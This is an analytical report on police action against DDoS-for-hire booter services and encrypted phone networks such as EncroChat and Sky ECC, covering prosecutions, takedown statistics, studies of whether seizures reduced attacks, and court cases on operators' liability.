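In the first American wave, that December, the authorities seized 15 domains and charged Gatrel, Martinez and David Bukoski, who ran Quantum Stresser. Bukoski, who was also a client of Gatrel's AmpNode, pleaded guilty and got probation. Sergiy Usatyuk, a 21-year-old from Illinois, ran at least seven services, including ExoStresser and Betabooter, and was sentenced to 13 months in prison in 2019. He also had to forfeit $542,925, according to Naked Security's *Booter boss behind millions of DDoS-for-hire attacks jailed*. In 2020 an Israeli court gave the two owners of vDOS, a service behind more than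 two million attacks, six months of community service each.

In the December 2022 wave, prosecutors charged Dobbs and five other men, all living in the United States. Prosecutors in Alaska charged Dobbs and Joshua Laing, and prosecutors in Los Angeles charged the other four, who had all pleaded guilty by April 2023.

One of the four, Shamar Shattock, was 19 when prosecutors charged him over a booter called Astrostress. His partner, Scott Esparza, was not among the original six. According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 9 Months in Federal Prison*, Esparza knew his customers had no right to attack their targets and personally launched thousands of attacks. After the FBI shut the site down, he left Shattock a voicemail telling him to "clear" his social media accounts "so nothing gets linked back to us". Esparza went to prison in 2024. That July, Shattock was still awaiting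 sentencing, 16 months after his plea.

### Operators in other countries

In December 2024, American prosecutors charged Ricardo Cesar Colli, a 22-year-old in Brazil who allegedly ran a booter called Securityhide, according to the Justice Department's *2 Defendants Charged in U.S. Courts as Part of Global Crackdown*. There is no public report of his arrest, and Brazil does not extradite its native-born citizens. A second, unnamed defendant faces a sealed indictment in Alaska while the United States seeks an arrest and extradition. In the same operation, police in France and Germany arrested three administrators, according to Britain's National Crime Agency.

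In May 2025, Polish cybercrime police arrested four people in Poland who had allegedly run six booters since 2022, charging as little as €10 for an attack. CyberScoop's *Six DDoS sites seized in multi-national law enforcement operation* lists the services, but the authorities did not name the suspects. Several of the four had run sites whose web addresses prosecutors in Los Angeles had already seized, according to the Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

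A Canadian case shows a third arrangement. In May 2026, Ontario police arrested Jacob Butler of Ottawa on an American extradition warrant, and he faces charges in both countries (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). He is accused of operating Kimwolf, a botnet that allegedly worked with at least one booter, but no court has convicted him. SecurityWeek links Kimwolf and another botnet to a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about a thousand times what the FBI measured from basic booter plans in 2018.

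### The action week of April 2026

On 13 April 2026, 21 countries began the largest action against booter customers so far. They took down 53 domains, arrested four people and issued 25 search warrants. They also sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to users, according to the Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). Most were European, but Australia, Brazil, Japan, Thailand and the United States also took part. The Hacker News reports that the authorities obtained databases holding over three million user accounts, but does not identify the four people arrested.

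The main cases look like this, with the most recent known position for each.

| Operator and service | Country | Charging state | Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators of Webstresser | Britain, Croatia, Canada, Serbia | Not known | Police action in 2018 | Not known |
| Two owners of vDOS | Israel | Israel | Convicted | Six months' community service each |
| Sergiy Usatyuk, ExoStresser and others | United States | United States | Convicted | 13 months in prison |
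| David Bukoski, Quantum Stresser | United States | United States | Guilty plea | Probation |
| Matthew Gatrel, DownThem and AmpNode | United States | United States | Jury conviction, upheld | 24 months in prison |
| Juan Martinez, DownThem | United States | United States | Guilty plea | Five years' probation |
| Scott Esparza, Astrostress | United States | United States | Guilty plea | Nine months in prison |
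| Shamar Shattock, Astrostress | United States | United States | Guilty plea | Pending in July 2024 |
| Jeremiah Miller, RoyalStresser | United States | United States | Guilty plea | Not known |
| Angel Colon, SecurityTeam.io | United States | United States | Guilty plea | Not known |
| Cory Palmer, Booter.sx | United States | United States | Guilty plea | Not known |
| John Dobbs, IPStresser | United States | United States | Not-guilty plea, result unclear | Not known |
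| Joshua Laing, TrueSecurityServices | United States | United States | Charged, result unclear | Not known |
| Ricardo Colli, Securityhide | Brazil | United States | Charged, no reported arrest | None |
| Three unnamed administrators | France and Germany | Not known | Arrested in December 2024 | Not known |
| Four unnamed administrators | Poland | Not known | Arrested in May 2025 | Not known |
| Four unnamed people | Not known | Not known | Arrested in April 2026 | Not known |

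### How many arrests for how many closures

The six main actions closed about 165 domains and led to charges or arrests for about 22 people.

| Action | Domains or platforms closed | People charged or arrested |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 15 | 3 |
| December 2022 | 48 | 6 |
| May 2023 | 13 | None new |
| December 2024 | 27 | 5 |
| May 2025 | 9 | 4 |
| April 2026 | 53 | 4 |

The ratio is similar in the United States. Greig reports that when the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser in September 2026, it said it had charged 12 people in eight years and seized more than 100 domains. The 12 are probably the three people charged in 2018, the six charged in 2022, Esparza, Colli and the person in the sealed indictment. If so, the total leaves out Usatyuk. The department had already seized another NightmareStresser domain in 2022, but it would not say whether it had arrested anyone over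 the service.

These ratios make the police look less effective against operators than they were. Usatyuk alone ran seven services, and the four Polish suspects allegedly ran six. Some services also returned under new domains after police closed them. Ten of the 13 domains seized in May 2023 were new addresses for booters from the December sweep, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Authorities Seize 13 Internet Domains Associated with ‘Booter’ Websites*. Fewer operators are therefore still free than the number of domains suggests, though nobody has published an estimate.

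The gap is still wide, largely because seizing a domain takes much less work than identifying and arresting its owner. Nixon told KrebsOnSecurity that even a very fast cybercrime case often takes a year or more from crime to arrest.

### Why most customers get a letter

In April 2026 police sent about 3,000 warnings for every search warrant they issued. They could not have investigated everyone. Each customer would need a separate case in their own country, where police would have to show who was at the keyboard. Many of the three million accounts probably belong to people who signed up twice or never launched an attack. Prosecuting even the 75,000 users police contacted would overwhelm the courts, often over an attack that disconnected someone from a game for a few minutes.

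Some of these customers are also young. PC Gamer's *"DDoS is not a game. It's a crime!" Europol targets the youth* describes Europol's 2026 campaign, which used that slogan, as aimed at the young. A criminal record is a heavy penalty for a teenager's $20 purchase. Another reason to reach them early is that some customers go on to run booters, as Martinez did.

Many people believe that buying an attack is legal, which Nixon blames on the years in which sellers went unpunished. A letter from the police corrects the mistake at almost no cost, and a recipient who buys again will find it much harder to plead ignorance. Police use other cheap methods for the same purpose. American, British and Dutch authorities have bought search advertisements that appear when someone looks for a booter, and the National Crime Agency has set up fake booters that collect information about visitors and make buyers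 suspicious of the real ones.

A warning also carries a threat, because police may hold a record of what the recipient did. Many booters promise not to keep logs. Nixon says they are lying, and that operators keep logs so they can bargain with prosecutors if they are arrested. Gatrel handed over his logs in an interview with the FBI a month before prosecutors charged him.

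## What happened to attacks after the booter takedowns

Attacks worldwide took about six weeks to recover from the FBI's booter seizures of December 2022. After American authorities seized another 13 booter domains in May 2023, researchers could not measure any drop in attacks.

Both findings come from Vu and colleagues. Some of them had helped the police by testing and ranking the booters every week, so they had a stake in the operation appearing successful. They still concluded that its effect on attacks was short-lived.

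### Four partial counts of attacks

Nobody can count denial-of-service attacks directly, because a home connection that drops for ten minutes looks like an ordinary fault and few victims report it. Vu and colleagues therefore used four incomplete counts, each covering July 2021 to June 2023.

Two of the counts come from networks of honeypots, decoy machines that imitate the badly configured servers booters bounce their traffic off. When a decoy receives a forged request from a booter, it records the victim's address and sends the victim nothing. Hopscotch logged 4.6 million attacks and AmpPot logged 9.8 million. Neither can detect attacks that hijacked computers send straight to the victim.

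Netscout, which sells protection against attacks, supplied 32.9 million alerts from its customers' networks. The alerts include direct attacks, but only those of medium or high severity, so they may not include a five-minute attack on a teenager's router.

The last count comes from the booters themselves. About three-quarters of them publish running totals of their attacks as advertising, and the researchers visited 207 booters every Monday to record them. Operators could invent the totals, but Collier, Thomas and colleagues tested an earlier set in *Booting the Booters* and concluded that faking it would take considerable statistical skill. Even so, totals this large are hard to believe. Before the takedown, the booters together reported about 55 million attacks a week, while American prosecutors attribute 30 million to IPStresser, one of the biggest, over its whole life. The totals are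 more useful for showing when attacks rose or fell than how many there were.

### Which sites came back, and who visited them

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, in a median of 19 hours. The mean was 66 hours because a few operators waited several days to see what the police would do next. Most of the returning sites kept their name and changed only the ending of the web address. Operators announced the new address on Telegram, and some added free days to subscriptions to make up for the interruption.

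All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back. They took longer to return, a median of 42 hours, but the nine that had been seized before had become quicker at setting up a new site, with a median of one hour between registering a domain and having a working site on it.

Some operators also moved their domains out of American reach. Of the 49 domains seized in December 2022, 43 (88 percent) had American registrations, compared with 9 of 13 (69 percent) in May 2023. The second group is so small that two or three domains account for the whole shift, though one would expect operators to make this move after losing an American domain.

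A site that comes back online still has to attract customers. Vu and colleagues measured visits by hosting the police notice that appeared on the seized sites and logging everyone who landed on it. They recorded 2.7 million visits, nearly a third of them by bots. For the months before the seizures, and for the new addresses, they used estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, which closely tracked their own logs where the two overlapped.

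Before the takedown, the sites drew 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The sites that returned settled at about 5,000. The researchers call this a fall of 80 to 90 percent, although it is nearer 75 to 80 percent when calculated from their rounded numbers. The seizures of May 2023 cut visits by another 70 percent, but this time traffic recovered within two weeks. The remaining customers were probably the committed ones.

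Police could send out so many warnings because most visitors took little care to hide who they were. In the logs, only about 2 percent of visits came through a known proxy (a relay that hides the visitor's address), and none came through Tor, the anonymity network that drug buyers use.

### From coefficients to percentages

Attacks follow the school year and a long-term trend, so comparing the weeks before and after a takedown can mislead. Vu and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely from week to week. It predicts each week's attacks from the long-term trend and the month, with an added term that applies only to the weeks after a takedown. The coefficient on that term measures how far attacks fell below the level expected from the trend and the time of year.

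The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives attacks as a share of the expected level. For Hopscotch, the coefficient was −0.4991, which gives 0.607, so attacks were about 39 percent below the expected level. For the UDP attacks in Netscout's data (the type that includes bounced attacks), the coefficient was −0.1722, which gives 0.842, or about 16 percent below.

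The table applies the same sum to every count. Its last column gives the regression's estimate for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

| Count | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Modelled effect of the takedown | 95 percent range | Modelled effect of Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% fall | 3% to 62% fall | 37% fall |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% fall | 13% to 63% fall | 24% rise (not significant) |
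| Netscout, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% fall | 4% to 26% fall | 18% fall |
| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | 1% fall (not significant) | 8% fall to 6% rise | 20% fall |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% fall | 5% to 20% fall | 9% fall (not significant) |

The raw number of TCP attacks, which usually go straight to the victim, fell by a fifth, but almost all of that fall disappears once the regression adjusts for trend and season. The takedown's effect appears in UDP attacks, as one would expect if it worked by closing booters.

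None of the four counts shows a statistically significant change for May 2023, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in counts this noisy. AmpPot's coefficient corresponds to a fall of 33 percent, with a range from a 58 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, and Hopscotch's corresponds to a rise of 27 percent.

### What six weeks are worth

If a takedown cuts attacks by 40 percent for six weeks, it averts 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 weeks of normal attacks, or 4.6 percent of a year's total. By Hopscotch's figures, that is about 108,000 attacks that its sensors would otherwise have logged.

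This estimate is generous. With Netscout's figure of 16 percent, the reduction falls to about one week's worth of attacks, or 2 percent of the year's total. Hopscotch also recorded more attacks after the recovery than before the takedown, so some buyers may have only postponed their attacks.

The police would need about nine operations as effective as the one in December 2022 to keep attacks 40 percent lower for a whole year. They have carried out six large ones since 2018, and the one that came soonest after its predecessor had no measurable effect.

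*Taking Down Booters*, a summary for general readers on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, makes the best case for short disruptions. These disruptions waste operators' time and make customers nervous, and a few quiet weeks matter more in the school holidays, when children are at home and online. The stated aim is "ensuring the market never feels stable again".

### Christmas, and everything else the police did that month

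Police usually take down booters just before Christmas because they expect more attacks over the holidays. But Vu and colleagues note that attacks also commonly dip around Christmas, so a takedown then may look fairly successful even if it does nothing.

The last column of the table shows that the dip of Christmas 2021 was almost as deep as the one after the takedown in Hopscotch's data, and slightly deeper in Netscout's UDP data. The researchers call the 2021 dip milder because Netscout's UDP count reached its lowest level in the winter of the takedown. They also point out that only the later dip shows up in all four counts. That is a fair argument that the takedown had some effect, but they accept that their estimate may be an upper bound that includes the holiday's effect as well as the takedown's. In APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023), analysts with a different view of the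 same weeks say they were tempted to declare "incontrovertible evidence" of a link, but settled for a "probable" decrease after looking at the same period a year earlier.

Estimating how long the effect lasted also takes some judgment. The researchers chose the start and end of each takedown period partly by trying several dates and seeing which fitted the data. This is normal practice, but it tends to make them more likely to find a dip where attacks just happened to be low.

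The bigger problem for measuring the effect of prosecution is that the authorities did so many things at once. Around the same weeks as the seizures, American prosecutors charged six men, British police arrested an 18-year-old operator, and the National Crime Agency ran its fake booters. British and Dutch police also bought search adverts, and officers posted warnings on forums and in chat channels. The regression has one term for all of these actions, so nobody can tell how much of the 39 percent, if any, came from the charges.

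The May 2023 seizures came with no new arrests and had no measurable effect, but this doesn't establish that the lack of arrests was the reason. That round was also much smaller, it fell outside the holidays, and most of its targets had already survived one seizure. Any of these differences could explain the result as well as the lack of arrests does.

### Who carried the attacks afterwards

Booters that came back online after the takedowns lost most of their visits, and their traffic stayed low, but attacks returned in six weeks.

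Attacks recovered partly because customers knew of other booters. A quarter of the addresses logged on the seized sites appeared on more than one of them. According to the booters' own figures, the recovery came from small new services, none of which won a large share. Two large booters, which together reported over half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures and kept growing at about their earlier pace. Heavy users probably matter too. If a small group of customers orders most of the attacks, a site can lose most of its visitors and still launch almost as many attacks.

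The trade in attack capacity is more concentrated than the number of websites suggests. Smaller booters use software to order attacks from larger ones, which they then resell. After the December 2022 seizures, this software kept sending orders to the closed sites, and ten suppliers accounted for 97 percent of that traffic. The traffic fell by about 80 percent within a week. Months later, one customer, probably a reseller, was still requesting three-hour attacks on the same few victims, apparently without noticing that the attacks were not taking place.

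Closing a supplier that several booter websites rely on should disable them all at once. Collier and colleagues think this happened in April 2018, when police took down Webstresser and a number of smaller booters disappeared in the same weeks. But the effect on attacks was short, and new booters began to appear after a couple of weeks.

The FBI's December 2018 operation changed the market more, closing two of the three large booters that had dominated it. The third was left with about 60 percent of the attacks that booters reported. Growth resumed the following March, when one of the closed booters reopened under a similar name. Collier and colleagues thought this concentration would make the next takedown especially disruptive, because so much of the market now depended on one business. By 2022 two booters led the market and neither collapsed, so police never got to test the idea in that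 form.

Displacement to other booters is limited in the short run, because a small booter that suddenly receives a large rival's customers may not have enough servers and may stop working under the load.

### The dispute over the 2018 takedown

Collier and colleagues used the same kind of regression on honeypot data from June 2016 to April 2019. They estimated that attacks fell by 32 percent for ten weeks after the December 2018 operation. The fall was 49 percent in the United States and 27 percent in Britain, but there was no measurable fall in France, which has its own large French-language booter market.

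In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the same operation and found no significant fall in the attacks that reached victims. They used traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another. To learn what booter traffic looks like, they bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at their own equipment. They then compared traffic in the 30 and 40 days before the seizures with traffic in the same number of days after.

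Traffic to the machines that booters exploit fell after the takedowns. At the exchange, packets sent to one type of vulnerable server dropped to about a quarter of their earlier level. But the number of systems under attack did not change significantly. One of the four booters returned within three days on a domain its operator had registered six months earlier, and the researchers' old account details still worked there. The researchers concluded that seizing websites does little for victims while the exploitable machines stay online for anyone to use.

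Requests fell by three-quarters but attacks hardly fell, which is odd. Some of the requests may have been scans, in which a booter searches for machines to exploit without attacking anyone.

Another reason to be careful with the finding is that the study could have missed a fall in small attacks, the kind that knocks a gamer offline. To be sure of counting only real attacks, Kopp and colleagues left out any target that received less than one gigabit per second at the peak or was hit from ten machines or fewer, which removed 78 percent of the apparent targets. Their own cheap test attacks averaged only 1.4 gigabits per second.

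The second is timing. Collier and colleagues suggest that the other team's four months of data were too short to account for seasonal changes, but their own results point more specifically to an earlier dip. In their model, attacks were already 40 percent below trend for the eight weeks before the FBI acted, which they link to the sentencing of the men behind Mirai, a large botnet, and to other events that autumn. After the seizures, attacks were 32 percent below trend. A comparison of December with January would therefore have shown no fall, and perhaps a slight rise.

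The two teams can both be right if there were fewer attacks than there would have been without the operation, but no fewer than in the month before it. This reading depends on the model's estimate of the trend without the operation, which nobody can check.

### Do court cases reduce attacks by themselves?

Sentencings come closest to testing the effect of prosecution alone, because no website closes on the day of sentencing. Collier and colleagues found five events that coincided with a significant dip in attacks, and two of them were sentencings. The last column below gives the size of each dip multiplied by its length, as in the worked example for 2022.

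| Event | Modelled fall | Duration | Weeks of normal attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in Britain linked to vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Webstresser takedown, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Mirai sentencing, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

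The researchers don't believe the Mirai sentencing was as effective as the FBI's operation, although it looks that way, because its effect was strong in some countries and absent in others, and other events were disturbing the market at the time. The vDOS sentencing had no measurable effect in the United States. Two other sentencings of booter operators, in April 2017 and March 2018, produced no significant dip in the global count of attacks. The researchers concluded that court cases have no consistent effect on attacks, and that any effect comes from deterring customers rather than closing services.

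Their method also makes chance matches likely. They looked for weeks in which attacks fell below the model's prediction, then checked the news. With about a dozen police actions and court dates in under three years, including the vDOS sentencing six days before Christmas, some dips were bound to fall near one.

Collier and colleagues point out that an operator in custody, unlike one whose site is seized, can't reopen the next day, though they leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to work. The median reopening time of 19 hours after the December 2022 seizures gives their point some support. But attacks recovered in six weeks even though 23 booters stayed closed, so keeping particular operators out of business may not keep attacks down.

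The most effective event in the table came when HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised. The removal cost almost nothing and followed a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent. Customers could no longer easily find or compare booters, and a replacement forum attracted only about 800 members before it closed. Even for this event, it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the removal, because the 13 weeks also include the arrest of 34 booter customers in several countries in December 2016.

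Cutting off payments had a similar effect. According to research that Collier and colleagues cite, only 11 percent of vDOS customers who paid by PayPal switched to bitcoin when PayPal was no longer available. vDOS probably stayed profitable anyway until police arrested its owners.

### Adverts, fake booters and warnings

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when someone in Britain searched for a booter. The adverts said that booter attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

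The United States is the comparison because its booter users speak the same language as British users and use many of the same forums, but did not see the adverts. Collier and colleagues indexed attacks on each country to 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each trend. During 2017 the slope was 5.3 for the United States and 3.2 for Britain. During the advertising campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, which is essentially flat. Attacks on Britain stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts stopped, then jumped and began to grow again.

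The paper interprets this as evidence that the adverts kept new customers out, since existing customers already knew where to buy. The effect lasted much longer than that of any takedown, and the adverts cost very little. But the evidence comes from one campaign in one country, with one main comparison. The vDOS sentencing, which involved a British teenager, also took place in the month the adverts began. A police advert at the top of a results page takes a place that a booter might have bought, so it is hard to know whether people obeyed the message or just failed to find a seller.

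In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) tested police adverts more broadly, using seven European campaigns from 2021 and 2022. They compared the change in attacks where police ran adverts with the change where they did not. Vu and colleagues sum up the results of these later campaigns as mixed and short-term. The British result of 2018 was probably better than adverts usually achieve.

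The fake booter sites of 2022 received about 7,000 visits in two months. On their busiest day, 30 December, they had about a third as many visits as the seized and returned sites. Each fake site drew about four times as many visits as the average real one in the study, but within about a week they had almost no visitors. Visit counts don't measure whether the fake sites achieved their aim of making buyers suspicious of the real ones.

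Vu and colleagues read 1,704 posts on HackForums and 34,438 Telegram messages. Some forum users warned each other about traps, and hardly anyone still claimed that booters were legal. Five years earlier, forum users had mostly talked about how incompetent the British police were. Traffic on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 messages a week to 300 over two months. Two operators openly gave up and tried to sell their source code or find freelance programming work. These messages give only a partial picture, though, because posting takes little effort and people who kept buying attacks had good reason not to post.

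No study has isolated the effect of letters or home visits. Police arrested or cautioned customers in December 2016, during the HackForums dip, and there were few visits to people who had signed up to the fake booters.

### The actions since 2024

Measurements of the newer operations are limited, and none comes from a study like those above. *Infrastructure Trends and Traffic Insights*, a monthly report by the security company Vercara, records a 36 percent fall in attacks from November to December 2024 and calls it "likely tied" to that month's Operation PowerOFF. But Vercara detected only 3,102 attacks in December, did not adjust for Christmas, and counted 75 percent more very large attacks than in November. The early impressions of December 2022 had the same weakness, but they were tempered by a comparison with the previous year, which Vercara's report lacks.

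NETSCOUT's *DDoS Threat Intelligence Report 1H 2025* (2025) counts 8,062,971 attacks worldwide from January to June 2025, a period that includes the police action in May. NETSCOUT's *DDoS Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts more than 8 million from July to December and describes the number as relatively stable.

Totals like these could not have shown a success, so they do not prove that the May 2025 operation failed. In late 2022 Netscout was logging about 400,000 attacks a week, of which about 100,000 used UDP. A 16 percent fall in UDP attacks lasting six weeks would remove 96,000 attacks from a half-year total of about 10 million, or less than 1 percent.

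Measuring the effect of takedowns is also getting harder. Collier and colleagues noticed in 2019 that booters were moving from reflected attacks to botnet attacks, which honeypots of this kind cannot detect. By the end of 2025, NETSCOUT was reporting attacks of up to 30 terabits per second from botnets that website seizures do not disrupt.

The April 2026 operation could be the best test so far of warnings as opposed to seizures, because police sent so many warnings. They had earlier run shorter campaigns against "high-value target users", according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*. If a few heavy customers order most of the attacks, targeting them should reduce the number of attacks, but no before-and-after study has been published yet. NightmareStresser shows that a booter can operate for years after a seizure. It lost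 its first domain in 2022, and court documents quoted by Greig link it to hundreds of attacks since that year. Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026) calls it one of the longest-running services of its kind in the world.

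## Encrypted phone networks: Phantom Secure, EncroChat and Sky ECC

Phantom Secure, EncroChat and Sky ECC sold phones that exchanged encrypted messages only with other customers' phones. Police broke into the EncroChat and Sky ECC networks, collected more than a billion messages and arrested thousands of users. Convicting the people who ran the three companies has been much slower. Vincent Ramos of Phantom Secure is the only founder known to have been convicted.

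### What the customer paid for

Anyone can install an encrypted app such as Signal on an ordinary phone for free. The app scrambles each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the company behind the app can't read it. The encrypted phone networks used encryption no stronger than this. They charged for a handset without the parts that might expose its owner, a way to erase it remotely, and a circle of contacts that strangers could not easily join.

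Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, bought BlackBerry phones, removed the camera, microphone and GPS, and installed an encrypted email program that used servers in Panama and Hong Kong. Customers paid $2,000 to $3,000 for six months. An EncroChat phone cost about €1,000, plus €1,500 for a six-month subscription, and its owner could wipe it by typing a special PIN on the lock screen. Sky ECC was an app on modified smartphones. Matrix, a later network unrelated to the open messaging standard of the same name, charged €1,300 to €1,600 for a phone with six months' service, according to *Matrix-verdachte op vrije voeten* (2026), a report by the Dutch crime news site Crimesite.

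Customers bought these phones from resellers, who often took cash and did not ask for a name. Phantom Secure and Matrix accepted new customers only if an existing one vouched for them. These practices made undercover work harder and left the companies without a list of real names to hand over. If police seized a phone, the owner's friends could ask the reseller to have it erased.

These features all have legitimate uses. Companies routinely erase lost laptops remotely, and a journalist may want a phone with no microphone to protect a source. Prosecutors therefore could not prove a crime from the phones' features alone.

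The closed design also left EncroChat vulnerable because all its customers relied on the same servers and software updates. Anyone who controlled those could reach every phone at once.

### How prosecutors showed what Ramos knew

The FBI arrested Ramos, a Canadian, in Bellingham, Washington, in March 2018. He was already in the United States, so no other government had to extradite him. The Justice Department said it had never before charged a company's leaders with supplying technology to help criminals hide from the police.

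Undercover officers gathered much of the evidence. According to the FBI's complaint, a Phantom Secure representative assured a Canadian officer posing as a trafficker that he could write openly about shipping drugs. Officers also told the company that an associate was under arrest and asked it to erase his phone, which it did. In Las Vegas, Ramos told other agents posing as traffickers that the company had made its product "specifically for this".

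A 2014 news article reported that suspects in a gangland killing had used Phantom Secure phones and that this had delayed the murder investigation. Ramos wrote that the article was "the best verification" of what the company had been saying all along.

The erased phone is probably the most damaging evidence. Someone who erases a phone after learning that police are holding its owner is helping that person escape justice, whether or not the phone uses encryption. By contrast, the remark to supposed drug dealers in Las Vegas could be a salesman's flattery, and a firm selling privacy might well be pleased that the police could not break its product.

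Prosecutors based the charge on that kind of help, accusing Ramos of a racketeering conspiracy involving drug trafficking and obstruction of justice. If he had sold the same phones but refused to erase them after an arrest, and turned away buyers who mentioned cocaine, prosecutors would have had little more than evidence that he knew about his customers' crimes. The Supreme Court found such knowledge on the part of suppliers insufficient in *Falcone*.

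Vincent Ramos, the chief executive of Phantom Secure, pleaded guilty in October 2018 and admitted that his phones had helped traffickers move at least 450 kilograms of cocaine. In May 2019 a judge in San Diego sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $80 million. Prosecutors had also charged four of his associates, who were still at large when he was sentenced. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much a phone seller must know about customers' crimes to be convicted, and the case gives later courts little guidance on that question.

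### When the seller does not ask

A more careful operator avoids conversations like the one in Las Vegas. American prosecutors alleged that Sky Global, the company behind Sky ECC, had an "ask nothing/do nothing" approach to its customers. Against such an operator, prosecutors have to argue that the seller must have known its customers were criminals because nearly all of them were.

An appeal court in The Hague tested this argument in June 2026 in the case of Ennetcom, a network that police closed in 2016. Investigators had linked only about 800 (2.3 percent) of the roughly 35,000 email addresses Ennetcom had activated to identified users. The court ruled that this was too few to support a conclusion about the whole customer base, Crimesite reports. It acquitted the company and its co-defendants of the money-laundering charge based on the claim that the revenue came from criminals. It still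 convicted them of other offences, including forgery and taking part in an organisation set up to commit it.

The court was right to be cautious about the 800 identified users. Police mostly identify users they are already investigating, so even if all 800 were drug dealers, the other 34,200 might not have been.

French investigators had better figures for EncroChat. Of the 380 phones used wholly or partly in France, they found that 242, about 64 percent, had certainly been used for criminal purposes. The rest were inactive or had not yet been assessed. Counting every phone in one country avoids most of the bias in the Ennetcom sample, although the count covers well under one percent of EncroChat's customers. It shows that most of the customers counted were criminals, which is strong evidence against an operator who knew that, but it does not show that the operator knew.

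The Ennetcom judgment has already affected another case. In October 2026 a court in Rotterdam released a 32-year-old man from Amsterdam who is on trial with four others over Matrix. Prosecutors accuse him of belonging to a criminal organisation that laundered the income from Matrix phones and subscriptions, and of involvement in importing more than 1.5 tonnes of cocaine. His lawyer, Yehudi Moszkowicz, had relied on the Ennetcom ruling. He says the judges doubt that an encrypted phone service is a criminal organisation merely because of what it sells, but the court did not give detailed reasons. The release is surprising because the cocaine charge is based on Sky ECC messages and does not depend on Matrix.

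French prosecutors can also charge operators with failing to declare their encryption products to the government, as suppliers in France must. This is easier to prove than drug trafficking because it does not require showing that the operator knew of any customer's crime, but the offence is minor and would not justify the years in prison that prosecutors want for these operators.

### EncroChat: users first, founders later

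French gendarmes began investigating EncroChat in 2017, after repeatedly finding its phones on suspects. They traced the company's servers to a data centre in Roubaix, in northern France. From 1 April 2020 the French, working with Dutch police, sent malicious software through those servers to customers' handsets. The software copied the messages stored on each phone, then kept copying new ones. The messages were readable on the handset, so the police did not need to break the encryption.

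EncroChat noticed the intrusion in June, after police had been reading messages for about ten weeks, and told its customers to switch off their phones and throw them away. The police passed the messages to other countries, which used them to make arrests. Three years later, police had made about 6,500 arrests and seized nearly €900 million in cash and assets, according to Computer Weekly's *French court ruling may lead to legal challenges*. EncroChat had about 60,000 users, so there was about one arrest for every nine users.

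France obtained custody of the two men whom its investigators regard as EncroChat's founders, Paul Krusky, a Canadian, from the Dominican Republic and Seiji Godo from Switzerland. Neither is publicly known to have been tried. No operator was arrested before the 6,500 arrests, and the network had already shut down when the founders reached Paris.

### Sky ECC and the man who waited in jail

Jean-François Eap founded Sky Global in Canada in 2010. Police used a different method against its network than against EncroChat. From June 2019 the French intercepted traffic at Sky's servers, which were also in Roubaix, and Dutch specialists developed a way to decrypt it. By February 2021 police could read messages live, and on 9 March Belgian police raided 200 premises.

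Computer Weekly's *Sky ECC distributor released from French custody pending trial* reports that investigators obtained an estimated 1.7 billion messages. A defence lawyer puts the number of devices at 170,000, which would mean an average of 10,000 messages per device, or about 16 a day for 21 months.

Three days after the raids, a grand jury in the Southern District of California indicted Eap and Thomas Herdman, a Canadian who distributed the phones. Prosecutors accused both men of racketeering and of knowingly helping people to import and sell drugs. Eap denied the allegations and said that the company existed to protect privacy. Computer Weekly has reported that Sky ECC gave free phones to a Canadian police force. That is some evidence against the idea that the business was built for traffickers, though a company can supply both. Computer Weekly also reported that Eap was still living and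 running businesses in Canada in early 2025. He is also named in a French indictment, along with more than 30 other people who owned or worked for Sky's distributors or resold the phones.

Herdman held a lower position. In 2017 he took a job with LevUp Technologies, which had a contract to distribute Sky phones. American undercover agents posing as customers first contacted him in June 2019. After the indictment he agreed to a "proffer session", a meeting at which a suspect tells prosecutors what he knows, usually in the hope of better treatment. He travelled from France, where he was living, to Madrid to meet the Americans. A French judge signed a warrant for him on 31 May 2021, and Spanish police arrested him in Madrid on 3 June. Spain surrendered him to France 15 days later.

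He then spent four years in custody without a trial. French prosecutors charged him with 22 offences, including laundering drug money and the minor offence of supplying encryption equipment without properly declaring it. He denies all the charges. He was the only person named in the French case who was in custody.

The courts refused to release him at least four times between August 2024 and February 2025, even though a prosecutor had recommended bail of €5 million. On 26 June 2025 a Paris court released him on a guarantee of reportedly €80,000 and €5,000 a month. He must wear an electronic bracelet, stay in the Paris region, be at home from 6pm to 10am and avoid his co-defendants. He came to the hearing with facial injuries. His daughter says prison officers beat him, and the prison has not commented publicly.

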